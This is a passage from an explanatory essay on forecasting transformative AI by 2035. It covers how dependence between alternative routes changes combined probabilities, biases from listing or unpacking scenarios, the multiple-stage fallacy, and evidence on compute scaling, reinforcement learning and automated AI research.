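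Second programs still helped considerably, and those from a different kind of author helped most. But the experiment can't provide a figure for routes to TAI. The next decade will happen only once, so forecasters can't count how often scaling and automated research fail together. They have to judge the dependence from what they know about the routes.

### After one route has failed

The most convenient way to make that judgement is to take the routes in order. Either route A succeeds, or it fails and route B has to succeed in its absence. This is the chain rule:

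P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

Suppose routes A and B each have a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, B's chance is still 30% after A has failed, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. If A's failure lowers B's chance to 10%, the total is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%, and the second route adds 7 points instead of 21.

The number to estimate is the conditional probability that B succeeds given that A has failed, since B's marginal probability of 30% doesn't appear in the formula. Qureshi claims in *Pathways to short TAI timelines* that recursive improvement could still deliver TAI in time if scaling stalls, which means that this conditional probability is above zero. To know how much recursive improvement adds, we would need to know whether that probability is 3% or 30%.

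The marginal probability is still useful as a check. A forecaster who gives B 30% overall, but only 10% after A fails, must believe that B does far better when A succeeds. The 30% is an average over both cases:

0.3 = 0.3 × P(B given A) + 0.7 × 0.1

This makes P(B given A) about 77%. If that seems much too high to her, one of her other figures is wrong. She may have chosen the 30% while imagining a world in which A was going well.

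The same dependence that makes it less likely that at least one route succeeds makes it more likely that all of them do. For these two routes, the probability that both succeed is 9% if they are independent and 23% if B falls to 10% after A fails. Someone who ignores dependence will therefore tend to be too optimistic when combining alternative routes and too pessimistic when multiplying the probabilities of required steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to use conditional probabilities for this reason. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they agreed that AI progress, running costs and the necessary scale of manufacturing were "massively correlated". They gave a 46% chance that chip production would grow enough if the earlier steps succeeded, and said the figure would be much lower without that assumption.

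The chain rule extends to any number of routes, using each route's probability of success given that all the earlier ones have failed. Applied to the five routes at 20%, it shows why a shared condition so greatly reduces the chance that at least one succeeds.

| Route | Independent: chance after earlier failures | Independent: running total | Shared condition: chance after earlier failures | Shared condition: running total |
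|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 36% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Third | 20% | 49% | 7% | 35% |
| Fourth | 20% | 59% | 4% | 37.5% |
| Fifth | 20% | 67% | 2% | 39% |

In the shared-condition case, each failure is evidence that the condition doesn't hold. The condition's probability falls from 40% to 25% after one failure and to 4% after four. The fifth route then has a 2% chance of success, although someone who ignored the earlier failures would still give it 20%.

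The order in which we count the routes changes how much each one adds, but not the total. Each of these five adds 20 points if it comes first and about one point if it comes last, so how much a route adds depends on which routes have already been counted.

### When a failure helps another route

Dependence can also raise the total. If A's failure frees money, chips and researchers for B, B may become more likely to succeed. Suppose each route has a 30% chance overall, but B's chance is 40% if A fails. The total is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%, compared with 51% for independent routes. Statisticians call this negative dependence, because success on one route is associated with failure on the other.

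B's chance of success after A fails can't exceed 0.3/0.7, or 43%, unless its overall chance is above 30%. At that limit, A and B never both succeed, and the chance that at least one does reaches the upper Fréchet bound of 60%. If B's chance after A fails is 40%, B must succeed only about 7% of the time when A succeeds to keep its overall chance at 30%, perhaps because investors abandon B as soon as A looks certain to work.

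Almeida and colleagues found negative dependence in only a few of the groups they tested, where a human-written program and one from a language model failed together less often than independent programs would have. They caution that results for the most reliable programs can be inflated when a single type of fault dominates.

The failure of one route to TAI can free resources for route B, but it can also reveal that the problem is harder than expected. Whether B's chance rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. The deadline also matters, because researchers who switch from a stalled route to a neglected one in 2033 have little time to finish by 2035.

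Routes can help each other without competing for resources. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence and notes that they don't block each other and that progress on one may boost the others. Help from route A to route B raises the total probability of TAI only if it reaches B in futures where A doesn't produce TAI. If A produces TAI by itself and also makes B succeed, the total is unchanged, because one success was enough. If A stalls but leaves behind better chips or useful AI research assistants, B is more likely to succeed and the total rises.

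### When the first route arrives

The formulas above all concern a fixed deadline. To get a whole timeline, give each route its own arrival date. TAI arrives on the earliest of them:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, T₅)

If the routes to TAI are independent, the probability that TAI hasn't arrived by a given date is the product of the probabilities that each route hasn't succeeded by then. A route's rate is its chance of succeeding per year, given that it hasn't succeeded yet. Because the probabilities multiply, the rates add, so five routes with equal rates together have five times the rate of one.

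Suppose the rate r is constant. The probability that a route has arrived within t years is then 1 − e^(−rt). Setting this to 20% at ten years gives r = 0.0223, or a little over 2% a year. The median wait is ln 2 / r:

- for one route, 0.693 / 0.0223 ≈ 31 years;
- for five independent routes, 0.693 / (5 × 0.0223) ≈ 6.2 years.

A forecaster could therefore expect each route to take about three decades and, without contradiction, expect TAI in little more than six years. But if the five routes always arrived together, the median time to TAI would still be 31 years.

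The constant rate is a simplification. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so the real rate may be low at first and higher later. If no route could produce TAI in the first five years, and each then had a constant rate that gave it a 20% chance of doing so by year ten, the median for five independent routes would be 8.1 years instead of 6.2. The chance of TAI within ten years would still be 67%.

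A shared condition changes the timeline more. Suppose the condition has the same 40% chance as before of holding permanently, and otherwise never holds. If it holds, each route has a constant rate of success that gives it a 50% chance of succeeding within ten years.

| Years from now | One route, constant rate | Five independent routes | Five routes with a shared condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 43% | 33% |
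| 10 | 20% | 67% | 39% |
| 20 | 36% | 89% | just under 40% |
| 40 | 59% | 99% | just under 40% |

The last column has no median, because the curve flattens below 40% and never reaches 50%. A forecaster with this view who has to name a median year can only answer "never", although she gives TAI a one-in-three chance within five years. If the condition could be met later, for example when a chip shortage ended, the curve could rise again and might eventually cross 50%.

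Ten years without TAI would also affect the forecasts for the two groups of five routes differently. If the routes are independent and have constant rates, the probability of TAI in the following decade is still 67%. If they depend on the shared condition, ten years of failure on all five routes reduce the probability that the condition holds from 40% to 2%, and the chance of TAI in the following decade is then also about 2%.

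## Does listing more routes make a forecast better or only higher?

When routes depend on the same condition, adding ten more can leave a forecast almost unchanged. A longer list might still help a forecaster whose estimate was too low because they had overlooked something, but it might just as easily raise an estimate that was already right. Putting numbers on Qureshi's scenario tree makes it easier to tell these cases apart.

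### Numbers for the tree

The numbers here are illustrative, since Qureshi published none. Suppose there is a 40% chance that scaling meets no serious bottleneck before 2035. If it meets none, there is a 50% chance that direct recursive improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research, also gets going. The probability of TAI by 2035 is then 70% with recursive improvement and 40% without it.

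In the other 60% of futures, scaling stalls. Economic feedback, in which AI products earn money for more chips, has a 30% chance of restarting progress, and the chance of TAI is then 30%. If economic feedback fails, the chance of TAI depends on direct recursive improvement. It is 70% if that improvement is strong (10% likely), 30% if it is moderate (20% likely) and zero if it is absent (70% likely).

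| Scenario | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Engine | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 14.0% |
| Straight Path | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 8.0% |
| Rising Tide | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 5.4% |
| New Engine | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 2.9% |
| New Spark | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 2.5% |

The five scenarios have a combined probability of 33%. A forecaster could split Dual Engine into three variants, according to whether AI systems first take over programming, experiment design or chip design. If the variants have probabilities of 6%, 5% and 3%, the list grows from five scenarios to seven, but the total is still 33%. Further splits could divide the same 33% among fifty scenarios.

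The forecast depends much more on the probabilities used than on the number of routes. With these numbers, TAI arrives by 2035 in 55% of the futures where scaling continues and in 18% of those where it stalls. Raising the chance that scaling avoids a bottleneck from 40% to 60% increases the overall chance of TAI by 2035 from about 33% to 40%, a bigger change than removing Rising Tide from the list would make.

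Qureshi went from five scenarios to seven by adding two that rest on a new approach to AI, not by splitting existing ones. The two fit most naturally in the last branch of the tree, where scaling stalls and nothing overcomes the stall. That branch holds 29% of the probability, and so far it has had no chance of TAI. If a new approach has a 5% chance of producing TAI there, the total rises by 1.5 points, to about 34%. This increase is legitimate because the extra scenarios cover futures that the forecaster had wrongly treated as certain failures.

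### When a new route is news

A careful forecaster would already have allowed for routes she hasn't thought of. Suppose she gives 33% to the scenarios on her list and 4% to a catch-all for ways of reaching TAI by 2035 that she can't name, for a total of 37%. A year later, someone describes a route she had never considered, and she gives it a 2% chance. If it is the sort of route her catch-all was meant to cover, she moves two points from the catch-all to the list, and her total stays at 37%. The same discovery improves the forecast of a colleague who has the same list but no catch-all, raising it from 33% to 35%.

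A forecaster may not be able to put a probability on possibilities she hasn't thought of. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two things a catch-all might mean. It could stand for every possibility the forecaster has missed, though they doubt she could form a clear idea of that. It could also stand for whatever she suspects she may have left out, which they think people reason about quite normally. Their main example is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker can't list the unforeseen side effects, but she can remember that such effects of big technological changes have often been bad, and reject the proposal even though it looks good on every outcome she can describe.

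People have failed to foresee obstacles to TAI as well as methods for reaching it. A forecaster who reserves 4% for unknown routes should therefore also ask how much she has reserved for unknown reasons the known routes might fail, since reading a list of routes won't remind her to.

A discovery can also be evidence about how close TAI is, apart from the probability of the route itself. Its weight depends on how much more likely the discovery would be if TAI were near (by 2035) than if it were far (later or never):

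odds after = odds before × P(discovery given near) / P(discovery given far)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one in three chance that TAI is near, which is odds of 1 to 2, and then learns that people have discovered a new route. If that discovery is twice as likely when TAI is near as when it isn't, her odds become 1 to 1 and her probability 50%. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, her probability rises to about 35%. If people would have come up with the route whether or not TAI was near, her probability should stay at one in three.

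Descriptions of possible routes seem to be in that last group, or close to it. Vinge listed four in 1993, when TAI was at least 33 years away, and Bostrom listed five in 2014. As more people write about the subject, they will also describe more routes, whether or not the technology is close.

A demonstration, unlike another entry on a list of routes, can be evidence for shorter timelines. Sceptics of scaling used to cite language models' poor results on ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning, as a sign that these systems lacked the generality TAI would need. Then OpenAI's o-series models, which spend longer reasoning before they answer, did far better. Qureshi notes that this somewhat undermined the sceptics' argument. The result was less likely if current methods could not lead to TAI, so it gave forecasters some reason to move towards earlier dates. How far they should have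 moved is arguable, since a system can be good at puzzles and still be far from transforming an economy.

### Making room for a new possibility

Ordinary Bayesian learning removes possibilities. Someone who learns that a playing card is red rules out the black cards and scales up the probabilities of the red ones until they sum to one. *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), proposes a rule for the opposite case, in which a person discovers a possibility that was missing from her list. Columbus presumably allowed for drowning, turning back and reaching India, but could not have allowed for an unknown continent. Another of the paper's examples is closer to a new route to TAI. When Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, electricity and explosions were already familiar, but physicists had found a new way to produce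 them.

Under the rule, the new possibility lowers the probability of every old one by the same proportion, so the ratios between them don't change. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to TAI by 2035 through scaling, 10% to TAI by then through automated research, and 70% to no TAI by then. She learns of another route and gives it 5%. Each old figure falls by a twentieth, to 19%, 9.5% and 66.5%. Her total for TAI rises from 30% to 33.5%, which is less than the full five points because 1.5 of them came from the other two routes. If she had instead learned of a new obstacle and given it 5%, the same rule would have lowered her total to 28.5%.

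The rule doesn't supply the 5% itself. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, call this a notable feature of the rule and work out what else a person would need to know. If a newly discovered option is independent of the existing ones, she needs only the probabilities of its possible results. Otherwise, she also needs its correlation with the existing options. For example, whether fracking pollutes groundwater probably has nothing to do with whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. But a person's risk of catching HIV from a shared needle and the risk from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. Routes to TAI that all need chips and electricity are more like the HIV case, so even a good estimate for the new route wouldn't be enough to determine the total.

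Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement, because a new possibility can change how the old ones compare. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. You now think an affair is less likely, relative to an ordinary friendship, than you did before. The same thing can happen with routes to TAI. Longer thinking gave developers a second way to use computing power, and the ARC results weakened an objection to the first way, so forecasters had no reason to keep the old ratios fixed.

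They do defend a constraint on people who expect to learn of new possibilities. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, as long as the only change she foresees is becoming aware of more possibilities. If she breaks this rule, someone can offer her a series of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee her a loss. The constraint doesn't apply if she expects something to distort her judgement in the meantime.

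A forecaster who would raise her forecast when researchers find a promising new route should lower it when they don't, though few people seem to do so. Suppose her forecast is 33%, and she thinks there is an even chance that researchers will find such a route in the next year, which would raise it to 40%. Then a year without one should lower it to 26%, because the average of 40% and 26% is 33%. If she would instead stay at 33% after an empty year, the average of her two possible forecasts is 36.5%, and that should be her forecast now.

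### How lists affect people's estimates

So far the forecaster has made no mistakes in judging probabilities. But experiments show that the way someone presents possibilities changes how likely real people think they are.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how often each was the cause, and on average they put about 8% in the last branch. A second group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, ignition system and mischief. Going by the first group's answers, the second group should have put about 47% in "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics did better,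 but they still put about 22% there when it should have been 44%.

People in these experiments largely overlooked causes they weren't shown. A forecaster who has only thought about scaling may be overlooking every other route in the same way, and a longer list would help her. But when the researchers split one branch into two, people judged it a more important cause in total. Dual Engine was split in the same way above, but there the arithmetic kept the total fixed.

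Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked Stanford students to estimate the share of US deaths due to various causes. Dividing a category into narrower causes, which they called "unpacking", produced higher totals. The average estimate for natural causes as a whole was 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate was 32% as a whole and 53% when unpacked.

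The true figures at the time were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural ones. Unpacking therefore improved the first estimate and worsened the second, although it raised both by a similar amount. When itemising raises an estimate, the increase alone doesn't show whether the estimate has become more accurate.

Expertise only partly protects against this effect. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political forecasts, describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) how he had specialists work through detailed scenarios, including some about whether Quebec would leave Canada. The exercise made many outcomes seem more likely at once, so the probabilities the specialists gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among the experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas instead of one big one and were usually the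 better forecasters. They seem to have been more susceptible because they were good at imagining how things might happen.

An older experiment supports the argument from several routes. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. Most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, which wins 50% of the time, than on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was one-tenth red, putting the marble back each time, which wins 52% of the time. But they preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was nine-tenths red, which wins 48% of the time, to the single draw. They seem to have started from the chance of red on one try, 10% or 90%, and not adjusted it enough for the seven tries.

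So people may underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things happens. The experiment is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size, because the people who chose wrongly gave up only two percentage points.

Which bias matters more depends on how the forecaster gets to her total. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the chance of each draw and had to combine seven of them in their heads. A forecaster can use a calculator, so this bias mainly affects people who look at a list of unlikely routes and estimate the total without calculating it. The draws were also independent, which routes to transformative AI may not be. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five routes a 20% chance and guesses a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. The formula for independent routes gives 67%. She may be making the same mistake as Bar-Hillel's participants, or she may have noticed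 that the routes share a bottleneck.

Unpacking affects the probabilities people assign to each route, and correct arithmetic won't fix that. Every figure for a route to TAI, including New Engine, is a judgement, and a detailed story raises it. A reader who has just finished seven vivid scenarios with no numbers attached is therefore more likely to forecast too high than too low, while someone who has followed a single route for years and never listed the others is more likely to forecast too low.

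Unpacking the failures as well is a partial remedy. The tree above has six endings in which TAI does not arrive by 2035:

- scaling keeps going and isn't enough by itself (12%);
- scaling and automated research both work and still fall short (6%);
- economic feedback restarts progress too late (12.6%);
- strong recursive improvement runs out of time (1.3%);
- moderate recursive improvement does (5.9%);
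- scaling stalls and nothing replaces it (29.4%).

Anyone persuaded by five stories of success should be slightly more persuaded by six stories of failure. The probabilities of all eleven must add up to 100%, which prevents the kind of inflation Tetlock saw.

### Ten steps to less than 1%

Breaking an outcome into pieces can also make it look too unlikely, if the pieces are steps that must all happen. In their 0.4% forecast for 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used these steps:

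| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Manufacturers can make cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
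| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The essay was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. None of its ten steps looks absurdly unlikely. Their geometric mean, the right average for a product, is about 58%, and 0.58 to the tenth power is 0.4%. Someone who thought every step 80% likely would still get only 11%.

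The third step lowers the forecast the most. They estimated that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and that hardware would improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. Because AGI might need far more or far less computation than a brain does, they allowed for a wide margin and gave this step a 16% probability.

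They anticipated the complaint about their method. They wrote that any forecast that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and that theirs could be unfair if it ignored parallel paths or used probabilities that didn't take the earlier steps into account. They said it did neither.

On parallel paths, they admitted that their otherwise general steps made one specific assumption, that AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on transistors, powered by electricity and made in expensive factories. On the second charge, they said they had adjusted several figures to account for the earlier steps, not only the one for chip production. For instance, they thought war and strict regulation would be more likely in a world on the way to transformative AGI, because rival states and frightened workers would see it coming.

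The best reply to this is that many of the steps aren't strict requirements, because a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, and better software can compensate for clumsier robots. Suppose the date depends on the sum of five independent factors, each equally likely to be better or worse than average. The chance that all five are better than average is 1 in 32, or about 3%, but the chance that their sum is better than average is 50% if the factors follow bell curves. A forecaster who multiplies five halves gets the first number when she needs the second. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because she is still requiring five successes when one big one might be enough.

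Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had partly dealt with this. Their 16% already combines a range of software needs with a range of hardware improvements, so good luck on one can offset bad luck on the other. Their figures for wars, pandemics and depressions are the chances that no such event delays AGI past 2043, so they allow for events that cause shorter delays. But they chose 70% for war on the assumption that AGI would otherwise arrive late in the period. Somebody who thinks the early steps are easier should expect AGI sooner, which leaves more time to absorb a delay, and should therefore raise the 70% too. If a critic accepts the invitation to put in her own numbers but changes only the steps she disagrees with, her answer will be too low given her own views.

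Another objection to the 16% is that if matching a brain takes as much computation as they supposed, matching human eyesight should have taken vastly more than anyone had ever used. Yet machines already equalled people on a range of visual tasks by 2023. They answered that they didn't think AI had to imitate neurons precisely, and that they fully expected it to beat people at many things while remaining expensive and uneven.

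Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also disagreed with their critics about learning and feedback. The critics thought that developers could cut a system's training time by running thousands of copies in parallel, and that AI able to do research would soon help with the robots and chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that learning in the physical world would stay slow, as it had for self-driving cars, where simulations leave things out and real collisions do damage. They suspected that the main disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself. If so, it concerns recursive improvement, which is a route in Qureshi's tree but has no step of its own in the table.

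Much of the gap between 0.4% and other forecasts comes from the stricter endpoint. An AI that transformed society just by doing scientists' work would count as TAI, and it might not need robots or have to cost less than $25 an hour. If the only requirements were developing the algorithms and avoiding the five kinds of derailment, the same estimates would give 0.6 × 0.38, or 23%. That is too high, because a research AI would still need affordable computing power and some way of learning its job, and the estimates are for 2043 instead of 2035. Even so, the calculation shows how a route that avoids four of the ten steps could raise the forecast more than fiftyfold.

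### The multiple-stage fallacy and its reverse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, named the general problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his explanation that people don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone well, and that they overlook other ways of reaching a stage. He adds that they avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

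Yudkowsky's best-known example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. A 50% chance at each stage gives less than a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably pictured Trump surviving the early contests without asking what else would be true if Trump did. Trump won, and although one result can't prove that 2% was wrong, it made people more suspicious of the method.

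Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. He had also looked for alternative paths and found none worth including. He gave reviving the frozen body directly, for instance, less than a 0.1% chance because the protective chemicals are so toxic. He conceded that it is very hard to fully imagine a surprising success, and that his first version had put too much probability on failure for "other" reasons.

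Kaufman also defended the method. Businesses routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the final figure. He wanted more than two examples before anyone drew a general conclusion. One weakness of the comparison is that a business can measure how many visitors reach each page, but we have no data on many civilisations trying to build AGI.

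If adding stages can make an outcome look too unlikely, adding alternatives should be able to make one look too likely. Critics of disjunctive arguments have proposed calling this the "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". Suppose ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of producing TAI by 2035. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%, but a cautious person who is reluctant to go below 5% for anything that sounds possible would get 40%. Suppose instead that ten steps must all succeed and that each has a 98% chance. The chance that they all succeed is 82%, but someone reluctant to go above 95% would get 60%. The same three-point error on each item raises the overall estimate by 22 points in the first case and lowers it by 22 points in the second.

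The error is harder to catch when it pushes a forecast up, because people seldom write the multiplication down. They say that transformative AI could arrive in many ways and leave the listener to supply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, published ten probabilities, and within days critics were arguing about what each one meant.

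## Which routes could produce transformative AI by 2035?

A forecaster has to know how each route works and how far it has come before publishing a probability for it, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did for each of their steps. The five routes that come up most often are more training compute, reinforcement learning combined with longer thinking, automated AI research, a new learning method, and brain emulation. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already combine the first three. New learning methods and brain emulation are still research projects.

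### More training compute

Developers build a language model by making it predict the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal settings, or weights, after each error. More computation generally produces a more capable model. Better software produces the same model with fewer chips, so researchers multiply the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software

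If a developer uses 5 times as much computation as last year and its software is 3 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 15-fold.

Hardware is the easier half to measure. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Most of that growth came from spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year.

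Spending can't keep growing like that until 2035. Nine more years would multiply the cost almost 80,000 times, so a run that costs $500 million now would cost nearly $40 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Growth until 2030 is easier to imagine, because the same run would then cost about $75 billion, and Epoch AI expects the trends to last that long.

The leading developers can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, they may hold a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, and after that their growth would depend on total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training runs have grown. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure,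 so a faster build-out would require an economic upheaval.

Estimates of software progress vary much more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) are all between about threefold and fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up to a level that others have already reached.

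Catching up is easier partly because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using about 3% of the compute. But a copy like this doesn't surpass the best existing model, so catch-up figures probably overstate progress at the frontier.

Some of the measured software progress may also come from hardware. Researchers led by Hans Gundlach compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A developer who adopts one such design and then keeps buying chips for larger training runs will seem to make steady software progress without inventing anything else.

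When training runs reach Kokotajlo's budget of 10^35 FLOP depends heavily on the software estimate. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and software added nothing, a run would reach 10^35 in 2037. If software has also improved threefold a year since 2020 and continues to, effective compute would reach 10^35 in 2030, or next year if the improvement is tenfold. The two earlier dates assume that efficiency gains carry over to training runs far larger than any so far, which nobody has been able to test. Even 10^35 FLOP might not be enough, a possibility Carlsmith's 65% allowed for.

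### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Developers have used it to teach models to write out long reasoning before they answer, which uses more run-time compute.

The combination has worked well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

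Improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, though. In his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used charts published by OpenAI and others to compare it with giving a model more compute at run time. Raising a model's score on a hard mathematics exam from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much run-time compute. Getting the same improvement from more reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much compute for that training.

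Part of the reason is that a model learns so little from each attempt. When it predicts text, it gets a correction at every word. An attempt at a difficult problem can run to tens of thousands of words, but afterward the model may learn only whether its answer was right.

Spending on reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it started small. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total cost, but another hundredfold increase multiplies that total by about 50. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* recounts that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not keep up the pace for more than one or two years because they would reach the limits of their infrastructure. Epoch AI thought progress in capabilities might soon slow as a result. The index hasn't shown that slowdown yet,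 and the two years are nearly over.

A different drawback of run-time compute is that developers pay for long reasoning every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training only once. In May 2026, demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Epoch's researchers found in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cost also matters less for the date of TAI, because the first laboratory system counts even if it is too expensive for wide use.

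A more serious worry is that reinforcement learning needs answers a computer can check. Mathematics and programming provide plenty of these, but running a company or choosing a research programme does not, because success may take years to show and nobody can rerun the attempt thousands of times. Reinforcement learning could take AI much of the way to TAI if skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks like these. If it carries over only weakly, the index will keep rising while the economy changes much less.

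### Automated AI research

Once AI systems can do all the research on AI software, progress speeds up if each improvement adds more than enough research effort to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

That requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double software efficiency. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Suppose that a fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to software efficiency, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

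| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort (r) | Time for each further doubling | Time for the first three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% less than the one before | 2.2 years |
| 1 | the same | 3 years |
| 0.5 | twice the one before | 7 years |

Epoch AI reports that published estimates of r fall both above and below 1, so they don't show whether fully automating research would set off an acceleration. AI systems also don't yet do all of the research.

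AI systems do a lot of the work of AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. One regular test measures how much a model can speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

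Anthropic also gave its models an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The AI agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

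Models are still weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path, and asked models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

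In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and people were involved in every area the company measured. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and that Claude investigated them and rated its own role. An outside rater might have been less generous, but some increase seems real unless Claude's standards also changed a lot in six months.

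None of these is a measure of research speed. Suppose a project spends 30% of its time coding, 40% waiting for experiments and 30% deciding what to do. If coding becomes ten times faster, the project takes 73% as long as before, so it goes only about 1.4 times faster. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

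Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out how close this is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year;
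- the increase in research effort from each extra ECI point, for which they have almost no direct evidence;
- the number of ECI points gained when software efficiency rises by a given proportion, for which they use 6.5.

The middle quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, which means each point must add at least about 15% to research effort. The estimate of the real figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding agent in early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point had added about 9% to productivity. To meet the 15% minimum, Claude would have had to make staff about nine times as productive.

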